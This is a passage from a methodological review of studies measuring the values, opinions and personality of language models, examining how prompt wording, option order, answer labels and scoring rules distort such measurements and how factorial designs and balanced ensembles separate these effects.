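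The templates also changed answers to individual statements. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Mistral's answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5's on 23. On the rest, each model's answers stayed on one side under all ten templates. Röttger and colleagues conclude that models may have something like a stable character on some subjects and a spread of possible opinions on others. If so, a single figure for sensitivity to wording doesn't show how much the statements differ.

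The choice of models limits how far these results generalize. Without pressure to choose, GPT-3.5 picked one of the four options for only one statement. In most of the invalid answers the researchers examined, models wrote that they couldn't express an opinion. The researchers therefore told the models to pick an option "or I will lose my job", and included this line in every prompt of the template experiment. GPT-4 still gave few or no valid answers, so they left it out. The experiment covers only two models, answering under pressure in early 2024, and both are far behind current systems.

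Röttger and colleagues also let the models answer in free text, for example as a blog post or a reply on a podcast, and had GPT-4 classify the texts. The majority answer changed from agreement in the multiple-choice format to disagreement in free text on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and no statement changed the other way. They describe this as a shift towards right-leaning and libertarian answers, because 67% and 70% of the changes on the economic axis went from left to right.

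A simpler explanation is that the apparent change of ideology may be mostly a change in response-form bias. On a plain reading, agreement is the left-wing answer to nine of the 14 statements in the questionnaire's section on the economy, so a model that merely became less inclined to agree would move to the right on those nine. The social axis works similarly, because many of its statements express an authoritarian view.

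### Larger models and a graded measure

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They found that the models were relatively consistent across paraphrases, and about as consistent as the 81 people who answered paraphrases of questions on controversial American topics. GPT-4 generated the topics, yes/no questions about each topic and paraphrases of each question, for the United States, China, Germany and Japan. The set contains about 8,000 questions if every paraphrase and translation is counted, but only about 760 distinct questions, each in five wordings before translation.

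The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Röttger and colleagues | Moore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The introductory question | The question itself |
| Wordings | 10 | Usually 5 or 6 |
| Answers | Four degrees of agreement | Mainly yes or no |
| Option order | Fixed | Random |
| Models in the main analysis | Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o and open models with 34 to 70 billion parameters |
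| Measure | Distance on the map and contradictory answers | Average distance between probability distributions |

Their measure accounts for part of the disagreement. Moore and colleagues read the probabilities of the option letters for each paraphrase, which gives one distribution per wording. They compare distributions by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

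For each question they find the central distribution that lies closest to all the wordings on average. The inconsistency of the model is the average distance of the wordings from that center. It is 0 if every wording gets the same distribution. With two options, the maximum is about 0.46, when the model is certain of "yes" under half the wordings and certain of "no" under the rest. (The formula itself gives 0.22 in that case with natural logarithms. The published maximum is its square root, so the reported scores appear to be square roots too.)

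This graded measure and a count of contradictions can give very different results. Suppose a model's probability of "yes" is 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under another. At a temperature of zero, the answer flips from "yes" to "no", and this counts as a contradiction, just as a change from complete certainty of "yes" to complete certainty of "no" would. The graded measure is about 0.035 for the small change and 0.46 for the complete reversal.

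A count of contradictions also rises with the number of wordings, for the same reason that strict scores fall. If a model has a 3% chance of departing from its usual answer on each template, independently of the others, it will contradict itself at least once on $1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%$ of statements over ten templates. Mistral did so on 23%. Its contradictions clustered on certain statements, so this calculation doesn't give its true rate for a single answer, but it does show that a model can contradict itself often over ten wordings while rarely changing its answer between any two. Moore and colleagues' measure is more lenient. They note that it becomes small when nine of ten answers agree, while entropy would still be about half its maximum.

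The choice of models also affects the results. Moore and colleagues excluded most smaller models from the main analysis because they couldn't answer multiple-choice questions reliably, so they say they can't tell whether consistency depends on size. They suggest that larger models may have fewer of the problems earlier studies found. This is plausible, but the filter also removed models that were likely to be inconsistent, so the conclusion applies only to models that handle the format well.

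The comparison with people is also less favorable to the models than it looks. People could answer only yes or no, so any change of mind counted in full, while a model's answer could shift slightly. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overstates human inconsistency. When they used entropy, the gap between people and models shrank.

The models showed a clear bias towards "yes", which could also explain some of their consistency, because a model that always says "yes" is perfectly consistent across paraphrases. To check this, the researchers looked only at questions where "yes" supports the topic, and found that overall consistency hardly changed. This suggests that the bias isn't a major cause of inconsistency. But the bias could still create consistency, because a model that always says "yes" would also get a perfect score on this subset.

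The same difficulty affects their comparison of topics. Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones. For the American questions in English, "yes" supports the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial questions but only 65% of the controversial ones. A bias towards "yes" could therefore explain part of the difference, but not all of it, since models were also consistent about sex education, where "yes" opposes the topic in some questions.

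It is doubtful that the wordings were equivalent in two cases. Two of the researchers read all the English paraphrases and removed only three of 657 on controversial topics. One of the three removed asked whether offering a path to citizenship is the government's "responsibility", while another wording asked whether the government "should" provide it. But outside annotators who judged the German, Chinese and Japanese versions considered all the paraphrases of a question equivalent in only 389 of 562 cases (69%), where random guessing would give 50%.

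At least one doubtful English paraphrase also remains in the published examples: "Can businesses refuse service to LGBTQ+ individuals on the grounds of religious beliefs?" The other paraphrases ask whether businesses *should* have this right, but "can" may be read as a question about what the law allows. A person who opposes such refusals could consistently answer "yes" to the "can" question and "no" to the others. Models' answers on this topic were still among the most consistent across paraphrases, so agreement between answers is weak evidence that the wordings mean the same thing.

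### Agreement beyond chance

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) presents models with dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must spare one of two groups, such as a boy or an elderly man. Each prompt ends with the unfinished sentence "it should save...", which makes most models name a group. The full study covered 19 models and 107 languages. To test the effect of wording, the researchers wrote five paraphrases of each prompt and ran them on Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B in 14 languages, including English, Chinese, Zulu and Uyghur.

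At least four of the five paraphrases led to the same choice in 75.9% of the samples. Jin and colleagues add that the figure is higher if only three need to agree, but with two groups to choose from, at least three of five valid answers will always agree.

Even random answers would often reach the stricter standard. A model that tossed a coin for every paraphrase would give at least four matching answers 37.5% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement between several raters, corrects for such luck. Here the paraphrases take the place of raters:

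$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of paraphrase pairs that get the same answer. $P_e$ is the share that would match if the answers were drawn at random from the overall mix of answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

The average kappa in the experiment was 0.56. By a widely used convention, values above 0.4 count as moderate agreement and values above 0.6 as substantial. The researchers also report a pairwise accuracy of 81%. Treating this as $P_o$ gives a $P_e$ of about 0.57, which is what we would expect if a model chose one kind of answer 68% of the time. Random answers with that mix would match in at least four of five paraphrases 53% of the time, so 75.9% is a moderate improvement on chance. This calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over languages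 and both models, and because a refusal would be a third kind of answer.

Kappa can also be low when a model gives the same answer to nearly every item. Suppose that 97.5% of a model's answers favor saving humans over pets, and that 96% of pairs of paraphrases match. Chance agreement is already $0.975^2 + 0.025^2 \approx 0.951$, so kappa is only 0.18. On a value questionnaire whose statements nearly all get the same answer, kappa can therefore be low because the answers vary too little between items, even if rewording changed few answers.

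The larger Llama model was more consistent than the smaller one, which supports the suggestion that size improves consistency. But in about a quarter of the samples, fewer than four of the five answers agreed. If all five answers to a dilemma are valid and split three to two, changing one answer can reverse the majority. Some of the disagreement may also come from translation errors rather than from the models, especially in languages for which translation software has little data.

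### A hundred rewordings of each item

PERSIST used the most rewordings of these experiments (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*). It used two questionnaires written for people, one with 44 items on the Big Five personality traits and the other with 27 on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The experiment measures personality rather than values, although a few items, such as "Make sure your plans benefit yourself, not others", come close to value statements.

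Qwen3 235B, a large open model, wrote 100 rewordings of each item, or 7,100 in all. Two of the researchers checked and improved them, but the paper doesn't give the number they changed. The prompts used a five-point agreement scale, and the temperature was zero for this part of the experiment. The researchers also gave the original items in 250 random orders. The models answered the items one at a time in a conversation that kept their earlier answers.

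For each item, Tosato and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the answers across runs. They then compared the runs with reworded items to those that only changed the order of the original items. The comparison covered 23 models:

| Models | Number | Change in variability with rewording | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 billion parameters | 19 | Not detectable | 0.244 |
| 50 billion or more | 4 | Increase | Below 0.01 |

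Rewording thus added variability beyond what reordering caused in the four largest models, but not detectably in the smaller ones. Across all the models, the effect tended to grow with size, though the rank correlation of 0.39 just missed the usual threshold for significance ($p = 0.067$). This seems to be the opposite of what the other studies found, where larger models were more consistent.

The two results are compatible because PERSIST compares rewording with another source of variation. When the models could see their earlier answers, variability rose sharply in the smaller models and fell in the larger ones. The smaller models therefore varied a lot before the researchers changed any wording. If two sources of variation are independent, their variances add. A wording effect with a standard deviation of 0.3 raises the total standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.42 in a stable model, but only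 from 0.8 to 0.85 in a less stable one, where it could easily go unnoticed.

When Tosato and colleagues repeatedly reordered the original items, larger models gave steadier answers than smaller ones. But in the version of the paper published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points. The researchers warn that part of the improvement may be a ceiling effect, because larger models gave more extreme and more socially desirable answers, and answers near the end of the scale have little room to vary.

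The researchers also tried to make the answers steadier by rewriting items that suit only people, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but variability stayed about the same. Letting models reason before they answered increased it. Unsuitable questions and a lack of reasoning before answering therefore can't fully account for the instability.

The result for the largest models needs some caution. With only four models, a standard test that counted each model once could not produce a p-value below 0.01. The reported test must have relied on the large number of items, so it shows that the effect is consistent across items in these four models but gives much less reason to expect it in other large models. One of the four is Qwen3 235B, which may respond unusually to sentences it wrote. Each answer also stayed in the conversation, so a reworded item could change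 the answers to later items as well as its own. Presenting each reworded item in a new conversation would isolate its effect.

The same model generated all 100 rewordings, so their errors may be partly correlated. Averaging them could therefore reduce the error much less than averaging 100 independent wordings would.

### Stable order and unstable level

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* separates two kinds of stability that a single consistency score combines. The researchers gave the Political Compass to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large, with each statement in a separate call and four repetitions at a temperature of 0.5. Unlike Röttger and colleagues, they paraphrased the questionnaire itself, in English, Spanish and French.

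Answers to the original and paraphrased versions correlated at 0.79 to 0.97 across the items, so a model that agreed more strongly with one statement than another in the original version tended to do the same in the paraphrased one. Yet four models' economic coordinates in English moved by 0.906 to 2.469 points. The largest shift exceeds the 2.125 points by which GPT-3.5's score moved between languages.

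Both results can be true because a correlation ignores the average level of the answers. Adding one point to every answer leaves the correlation at exactly 1 and raises the mean by one point. In a less extreme example, six statements have scores from 1 (furthest left) to 4 (furthest right), and rewording moves three of them one step to the right:

| Statement | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
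| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 3 |
| F | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.85, within the range the study found. No statement overtakes another in the ranking, although some ties form and others break. But the mean has moved half a step to the right.

A few changed answers are enough to produce the shifts in the study. Eighteen of the statements count towards the economic axis. If they all had equal weight, moving every answer three steps, from one end of the scale to the other, would change the coordinate by 20 points. A shift of 0.906 would then require about two answers to move one step each in the same political direction, and a shift of 2.469 would require about seven. The real questionnaire weights its answers, so the exact numbers will differ.

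However, the movement has to be in a political direction. If rewording made a model agree slightly more with everything, the changes in its answers to left-wing and right-wing statements would push the coordinate in opposite directions, and they would cancel out only if the two kinds of statement had equal total weight. A shift in the coordinate could therefore come from changes in the meaning of a few statements or from a general change in agreement on an unbalanced questionnaire, and the correlations can't show which.

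Different claims need different kinds of stability. The claim that a model supports free trade more strongly than low taxes needs the order of the items to stay the same across wordings. The claim that a model leans left by some number of points needs a stable level. A comparison of two models needs their levels to move by similar amounts. If rewording moves one model by 0.9 points and another by 2.5 in the same direction, two models that were one point apart can change places. In the same study, between four and five of the ten pairs of models changed order when the language changed from English to Spanish or French, although some of those models were almost tied.

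### Does the scoring cause the sensitivity?

Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that part of the measured sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score the answers. They studied tests with right answers, where a rigid scoring rule may accept "Paris" but reject "the French capital". A new prompt that changes how the model phrases its answers can therefore lower its score even when the answers are just as correct.

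This mechanism matters less for values questionnaires with fixed options, because a scoring program may fail to recognize an answer but is unlikely to record "Disagree" as "Agree". Nearly all the answers in Röttger and colleagues' template experiment were valid, so unrecognized answers can't explain most of the contradictions.

Free-text answers are more open to the objection. Röttger and colleagues found contradictions on ten statements for Mistral and 13 for GPT-3.5 when the models wrote freely. The GPT-4 classifier matched the human labels for 99 of 100 texts by Mistral and all 100 by GPT-3.5. But each model wrote 620 texts, so an error rate of 1% would mean about six misclassified texts. These could explain the contradictions on up to six of Mistral's ten statements, but only if each error fell on a different statement that the model had otherwise answered consistently.

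The most direct evidence against the objection comes from *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, which compared ways of scoring value questions. The size of the changes depended on the method, but the answers remained volatile under every method tested. A better scoring rule may therefore make a values study less sensitive to wording, but researchers can't assume it will eliminate the problem.

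The scoring rule also determines what a pooled score estimates. Suppose a model's probability of "yes" is normally distributed across wordings, with a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.52, so the model looks almost undecided. If the researcher instead sets the temperature to zero and records only the more probable answer, the model says "yes" under about 66% of the wordings and seems to have a clear leaning.

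The second method also needs far more wordings. Its individual answers are 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.47, so it takes about 90 times as many wordings to reach the same standard error. Reading the probabilities requires fewer wordings, but it is a valid substitute only where the probabilities match what the model would write. Moore and colleagues checked that their models put most of their probability on the option letters, and found no significant change in consistency when they added an option to abstain. In Röttger and colleagues' experiments, Mistral 7B chose an option for about three quarters of the statements without being forced, but GPT-3.5 almost never did, so for a model like GPT-3.5 the letter probabilities alone would describe an answer it seldom gives.

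## Factorial experiments that separate the sources of variation

Röttger and colleagues varied the introductory question, and Moore and colleagues varied the question itself, so neither experiment can show which matters more. A factorial experiment crosses several features in a balanced design, which lets researchers calculate a separate effect for each one.

A loose collection of rewordings doesn't allow this. Suppose one prompt contains the original tradition item and lists "Strongly agree" first, and the model's mean answer is 4.0. Another contains a rewording and lists "Strongly disagree" first, and the mean is 3.0. The gap of one point could come from the wording, the order or both. Running the two missing combinations gives the answer:

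| | "Strongly disagree" first | "Strongly agree" first |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Rewording | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Changing the order moves the answer by 0.8 under both wordings, while changing the wording moves it by 0.2 under both orders. So most of the gap comes from the order. The full table would also show any interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. If the last cell were 3.0, order would matter only for the original wording. Adding a hundred rewordings that all list "Strongly agree" first would not measure the effect of order.

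### Instructions and symbols against item wording

Schwager and colleagues combined their 625 prompts per item with five different characters for the model to play, giving 3,125 combinations per item. The characters are the signal, since different people should give different answers to a personality questionnaire. The option symbols and the wording of the character description, instruction and item should make no difference, so any effect they have is an artifact. The researchers tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the two questionnaires used in PERSIST, and took their item rewordings from it too.

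They compared answers by the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average number of steps that probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into another. With $F(k)$ for the probability of an answer of $k$ or lower, it is

$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} |F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|$$

Suppose one prompt gives 40% "Neutral" and 60% "Agree", and another gives 40% "Disagree" and 60% "Neutral". The second distribution is the first moved down one step, so the distance between them is 1. The formula gives the same result, because the cumulative probabilities differ by 0.4 at "Disagree" and by 0.6 at "Neutral", which add up to 1. The distance also separates a model that always answers 3 from one that answers 1 or 5 equally often. Both have a mean of 3, but the distance between them is 2.

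On the Big Five questionnaire, two prompts that should have been equivalent gave answer distributions that were 0.50 to 1.05 steps apart on average, depending on the model, with a median of 0.63. If the median model's mean answers were normally distributed across prompts, their standard deviation would be at most about 0.56. The earlier error calculations assumed 0.6 for wording alone, which was probably too high for models like these.

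In almost all the models, changing the instruction or the option symbols affected the answers more than rewording the character or the item. Qwen models were most sensitive to instructions and Llama models to symbols. Unlike the smaller Qwen models, the largest was also unusually sensitive to item wording. A small effect can be a bad sign. The smallest Llama model hardly reacted to some changes because it was ignoring that part of the prompt, including much of the character description.

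To compare artifacts with the signal, Schwager and colleagues calculated how much of the total variation each feature explains. The total is the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of the $N$ cells, divided by $N$. The variation within a feature uses only pairs that share the same version of that feature, and divides by the number of cells with that version. The explained share is

$$R_k^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{total}} - SS_{\text{within}}(k)}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

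Take an invented grid of two characters and two sets of symbols, in which the model is always certain of its answer:

| | Numbers | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Character 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Character 2 | 2 | 1 |

The six squared distances add up to 20, so the total variation is $20/4 = 5$. The two answers within each character are one step apart, so the variation within characters is $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$. Character therefore explains $(5-1)/5 = 0.8$ of the total. The two answers within each set of symbols are two steps apart, so the variation within symbol sets is $4/2 + 4/2 = 4$, and symbols explain $(5-4)/5 = 0.2$.

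The artifact share is the part of the explained variation that belongs to features that should not matter:

$$\text{artifact share} = \frac{\sum_{k \in A} R_k^2}{\sum_{k \in A} R_k^2 + R_{\text{character}}^2}$$

where $A$ contains the four artifact features. In the example it is 0.2. In the experiment it was above 0.5 for most models and most items. It tended to fall as models grew, but even the 14-billion-parameter models had items above 0.5. On the questionnaire about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, the median item was between 0.8 and 1 for most models.

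The artifact share depends on the choice of characters as much as on the prompts. One character is a 28-year-old who likes street photography, yoga and late-night coding, but these details give little indication of whether she is manipulative. Characters with clearly opposed personalities would explain more variation and lower the share without making the model less sensitive to option symbols. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their characters may have been too thinly described.

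They also describe the equivalence of the instructions as "close to definitional", which overstates it. One instruction asks how much a statement applies to the model, and another tells it to respond in a way that matches its description. A third includes a sample question about enjoying time with others, which could prime the answers about extraversion. Some rewordings also changed the content of the character descriptions. The photographer "sometimes procrastinates" over her finances in the original, but one rewording gives her "financial struggles" and economic pressure. Only the option symbols are clearly free of content, and changing them alone produced large shifts in several models.

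For pooled scores, the ranking of features by how much variation they explain matters more than their exact shares. Suppose that instructions explain 20% of the variation in a model's answers, symbols 15% and item wording 3%. Averaging over a hundred item wordings under one instruction and one set of symbols can remove only the 3%. It would be better to spread the same number of prompts over five instructions and five sets of symbols.

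Schwager and colleagues propose averaging over the whole grid to get predictions free of the artifacts, then comparing them with people's answers, but they did not test this. All 625 versions list the options in the same direction, so the average would still include any bias towards one end of the list. The experiment also measures personality in small models with reasoning switched off, so its percentages may not apply to values or to larger models. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh apply a similar analysis of variance to opinions. They ran a selection from a grid of 2,592 combinations of model, persona, framing and other choices on three questions from an American election survey.

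### Adding and subtracting a pair of questions

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses a factorial experiment to find out why models contradict themselves on yes/no questions about morality. (This is a different Huang from the one who led *Knowing But Not Doing*.) A model may answer "no" both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes it. The cause could be the word "no", its position in the prompt, or a reluctance to give an affirmative verdict. These three always occur together in an ordinary yes/no question, so their effects can't be separated.

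The experiment used 20 published moral dilemmas on topics such as sacrificing one person for others, redistributing money and assisted dying. Each offers a choice between following a moral rule and breaking it for the greater good, which is the cost-benefit option. Ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered in 23 configurations, each pairing a model with a reasoning setting. The experiment ran 1.35 million trials, each in a fresh conversation at temperature 1. Two dilemmas about a vet triggered refusals in some models, so the main results cover the other 18.

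The basic unit is a pair of questions that differ in one word: "Do you APPROVE" and "Do you OPPOSE". Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses the cost-benefit course when "yes" stands for it, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" stands for it. Suppose the answer depends on a stance $t$, from −1 to 1, and on a pull $c$ towards "yes". The pull helps the cost-benefit course in one question and hurts it in the other:

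$$p_+ = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(t + c), \qquad p_- = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(t - c)$$

Adding the equations removes the pull, and subtracting them removes the stance:

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1 = t, \qquad b = p_+ - p_- = c$$

For example, suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" half the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 90% of the time. Then $p_+ = 0.5$ and $p_- = 0.9$, so $z = 0.4$ and $b = -0.4$. The model leans towards the cost-benefit course, but it is also biased towards the word "no" or something that goes with it. A researcher who asked only whether it approved would have thought it undecided. Meyer and colleagues use original and reversed statements to separate attitude from agreeableness in the same way.

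The bias $b$ is small whenever a model is nearly certain, even if the pull is strong. Huang therefore also fitted a curve,

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where $\theta$ is a separately measured stance, $m$ is the model's susceptibility to the form of the question and $s$ is how gradually its answers change as the stance changes. With $m = s = 0.2$, a dilemma at $\theta = 0.3$ gives probabilities of 0.92 and 0.62, a bias of 0.30. A dilemma at $\theta = 1$ gives 0.998 and 0.982, a bias of under 0.02. A questionnaire full of easy moral questions would make this model look robust. Gemini 3 Flash seems to be such a case. Only three dilemmas were near its tipping point, and the fit attributes its small overall bias to two larger pulls in opposite directions.

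### Measuring the stance without "yes" or "no"

To check the stance from the paired questions, Huang had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was. The rating question had 24 forms, one for each combination of two numerical scales, two scale directions, three wordings and the two courses. The graded stance $\theta$ is the mean rating of the cost-benefit course minus the mean rating of the alternative, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, mean ratings of 0.7 for the cost-benefit course and 0.4 for the alternative give a stance of 0.3.

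The forms agreed fairly well. Huang measures incoherence as the spread of the stance between forms, after subtracting the noise from repeated runs. This spread ranged from 0.100 to 0.211 on a scale two units long. The coefficient from generalizability theory, which here measures how well a single random form preserves the differences between dilemmas, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. A form could preserve those differences very well and still be useless for ranking models.

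In the median configuration, differences between forms accounted for about 90% of the variation and repeated runs for about 10%, so running the same form again would have gained little. Nearly half of the variation between forms came from the choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should", and only 2% to 3% from the choice of scale. The three words don't mean quite the same thing, because an action can be acceptable without being what one should do, so some of the incoherence may be a reasonable response to different questions.

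Huang also removed the fixed options. The models stated in their own words what they would do, and other models sorted the answers. Of the 23,035 answers from 21 configurations, 97.5% committed to one of the two courses of action. The models that did the sorting came from two different families, agreed in 99.3% of cases and never assigned the same answer to opposite courses.

Across dilemmas, the stance from free text correlated with the graded stance, with a median $r$ of 0.87, and equally well with $z$ from the paired questions. This is some of the best evidence that a balanced average measures something beyond its own format, because the free-text answers contain no "yes", letter or list. But a correlation doesn't rule out that models lean further towards the cost-benefit course in free text on every dilemma. A direct test of averaging would compare this 0.87 with the correlation for each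 single form of the question.

### Two models with different biases

Huang asked each pair of questions with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. Let $d_{\text{yes}}$ and $d_{\text{no}}$ be the bias in each case. A pull towards the first option favours "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, while a pull towards the word "yes" stays the same. So

$$b_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yes}} + d_{\text{no}}), \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yes}} - d_{\text{no}})$$

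and the two parts add up to $d_{\text{yes}}$, the bias that a study with a single printed order would find.

This still can't separate the word "yes" from the affirmative verdict it expresses. Huang therefore added prompts to be answered with a letter, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Huang crossed the verb, the assignment of letters and the printed order, which gives eight combinations. Verdict attachment is any preference for the affirmative answer that remains after balancing the letters and positions.

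| | Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bias with "yes" printed first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 had the largest ordinary bias, at −0.91. Because this is a difference between two probabilities, the model must have answered "no" to each question at least 91% of the time on average. In this layout "no" was the last option, so the model's pull towards the last option added to its pull towards the word "no". When "no" was printed first, the two pulls opposed each other and the bias shrank to −0.48.

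The word "no" itself seems to have attracted Sonnet 4.5's answers. If the model had answered "no" because it was neutral, neither approving nor opposing the action, it should also have preferred whichever letter stood for "no", but its verdict attachment was close to zero. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the scoring program often couldn't read the model's answers. Only 43% of its complete sets of yes/no answers were usable, and the letter test is based on 11 dilemmas.

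*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also reports a pull towards "no", in five models that answered English questions about legal texts. But pairing the questions as Huang does suggests a pull towards "yes" in the four open models. Llama 3.1 8B said "yes" 67% of the time when asked whether it agreed that a text had some property, and "no" 41% of the time when asked whether it disagreed, so $b = 0.67 - 0.41 = +0.26$. The other three open models score between +0.20 and +0.30, and GPT-4o about −0.02. Braun compared the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of rejections under a neutral question, although a "no" to "Do you disagree?" means acceptance. The study used one prompt per condition and found no clear pattern in German or Polish, so none of these figures should carry much weight.

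GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary test with reversed questions, because its bias of −0.08 can't be distinguished from zero. But when letters replaced "yes" and "no" as the answers, it was strongly biased toward the affirmative verdict. The same happened with other pairs of labels, including numbers and plus and minus signs. Huang concludes that the yes/no questions hide a large bias toward that verdict.

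This conclusion is uncertain. If the attachment of +0.42 is also present in yes/no questions, something must cancel it. The obvious candidate is a pull of about −0.45 towards the word "no", but Huang's other tests don't show one. With the labels "I do" and "I do not", the words pulled Luna 0.29 towards "I do". The attachment may instead appear only when the model has to translate its verdict into a label.

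The other reason comes from Huang's supplement, which replaces the approve/oppose pair with two full questions, one about the cost-benefit course and one about the alternative. With these questions, Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and none of these values differs clearly from zero. A word pull of −0.29 towards "no" appeared instead. The +0.42 therefore describes how Luna responds to one way of reversing a question, and may not be a general property of the model.

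Reasoning reduced the biases, but unevenly. A thinking budget reduced Sonnet 4.5's ordinary bias from −0.91 to −0.22. For Luna, more reasoning lowered the verdict attachment from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22, while the ordinary bias hardly changed. Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting was nearly free of all the biases. Every configuration had at least one component that differed from zero at the usual significance level. After Huang corrected for the large number of tests and ignored very small effects, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one. The confidence intervals are based on at most 18 dilemmas.

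### What each average cancels

The design shows which prompts must be in an ensemble for a given bias to disappear. Let $y$ be the endorsement of the cost-benefit course on a scale from −1 to 1. For yes/no questions,

$$y = t + V(a + w + O c)$$

Here $t$ is the stance, $a$ is verdict attachment, $w$ is the pull of the word "yes" and $c$ is the pull of the first position. $V$ is +1 if "yes" supports the cost-benefit course and −1 if it opposes it. $O$ is +1 if "yes" comes first and −1 if it comes last. For questions with lettered answers, the pull of the letter A replaces $w$, and its sign changes when A switches from "yes" to "no".

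Every bias is multiplied by $V$, so asking "approve" and "oppose" equally often cancels them all. Balancing the printed order cancels only $c$, and balancing the letters cancels only the pull towards A. The table applies this to a model that is undecided ($t = 0$) and has the biases Huang measured. The last two columns give the probability that it would seem to endorse the cost-benefit course.

| Ensemble | Bias that remains | Sonnet 4.5 | Luna |
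|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rewordings of "Do you approve?", "yes" first | $a + w + c$ | 5% | 46% |
| The same, in both printed orders | $a + w$ | 15% | 49% |
| "Do you approve?" with letters, both assignments and both orders | $a$ | 52% | 71% |
| "Approve" and "oppose" equally often | none | 50% | 50% |

A hundred faithful rewordings would leave Sonnet 4.5 at 5%, because "yes" points in the same direction in all of them. Replacing the answer words with letters nearly solves the problem for Sonnet 4.5 but creates one for Luna. No choice of labels makes a one-directional set of questions reliable for both models.

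Balancing can remove the bias from the average of yes/no answers but still make a model with strong views look nearly indifferent. Because $p_+$ and $p_-$ must lie between 0 and 1, the sizes of $z$ and $b$ cannot add up to more than 1. With "yes" printed first, Sonnet 4.5's average bias of −0.91 limits its stances to an average size of at most 0.09. Over both printed orders, the limit is 0.30. Yet its graded stances on the same dilemmas ranged from −0.95 to +0.67.

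The equation also assumes that "approve" and "oppose" are exact opposites and that each pull is equally strong in both wordings. These assumptions matter, since the full-question version in Huang's supplement changed the size of the components in all three configurations tested. But Luna's stance hardly changed, moving from −0.16 to −0.11. The balanced stance may therefore be more reliable than the diagnosis of what biased the individual answers.

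Measuring a bias once and subtracting it from later scores would take less work than balancing every questionnaire. Huang tried something close to this with Haiku 4.5, using the fitted curves from the original dilemmas to predict its bias on ten new ones. The predicted averages were close to the observed ones, at −0.44 versus −0.49 for the word and −0.37 versus −0.32 for position. But the predictions for individual dilemmas correlated with the results at only 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. Such a correction might therefore work for an average over many items, but not for the answer to a single item.

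Biases can also change over time. Over seven weeks, a measure of order effects in Sonnet 4.6 roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, although the model's identifier stayed the same. The measure comes from only 11 groups of prompts, so the exact size is uncertain. A study that tracked the model with a single printed order could easily have mistaken such a shift for a change in the model's values.

### Balanced and haphazard ensembles

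Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, recommend averaging over prompt architectures, their term for arbitrary features such as the order and labels of the options, the framing of the question and whether it asks for an explanation. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as lists of countries, and asked which of two sets was closer to the third. They varied five features, with two versions of each, and used all 32 combinations as prompts for every comparison.

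GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time and the label B over C 74% of the time. When the labels were in alphabetical order and the question asked which set was closer, it chose B, the first option, 92% of the time. Gui and Toubia suggest telling the model about the design, but that didn't help here. After reading that the order and labels were random, GPT-4 chose the first option about as often as before, and Llama 3.1 switched to favouring the second.

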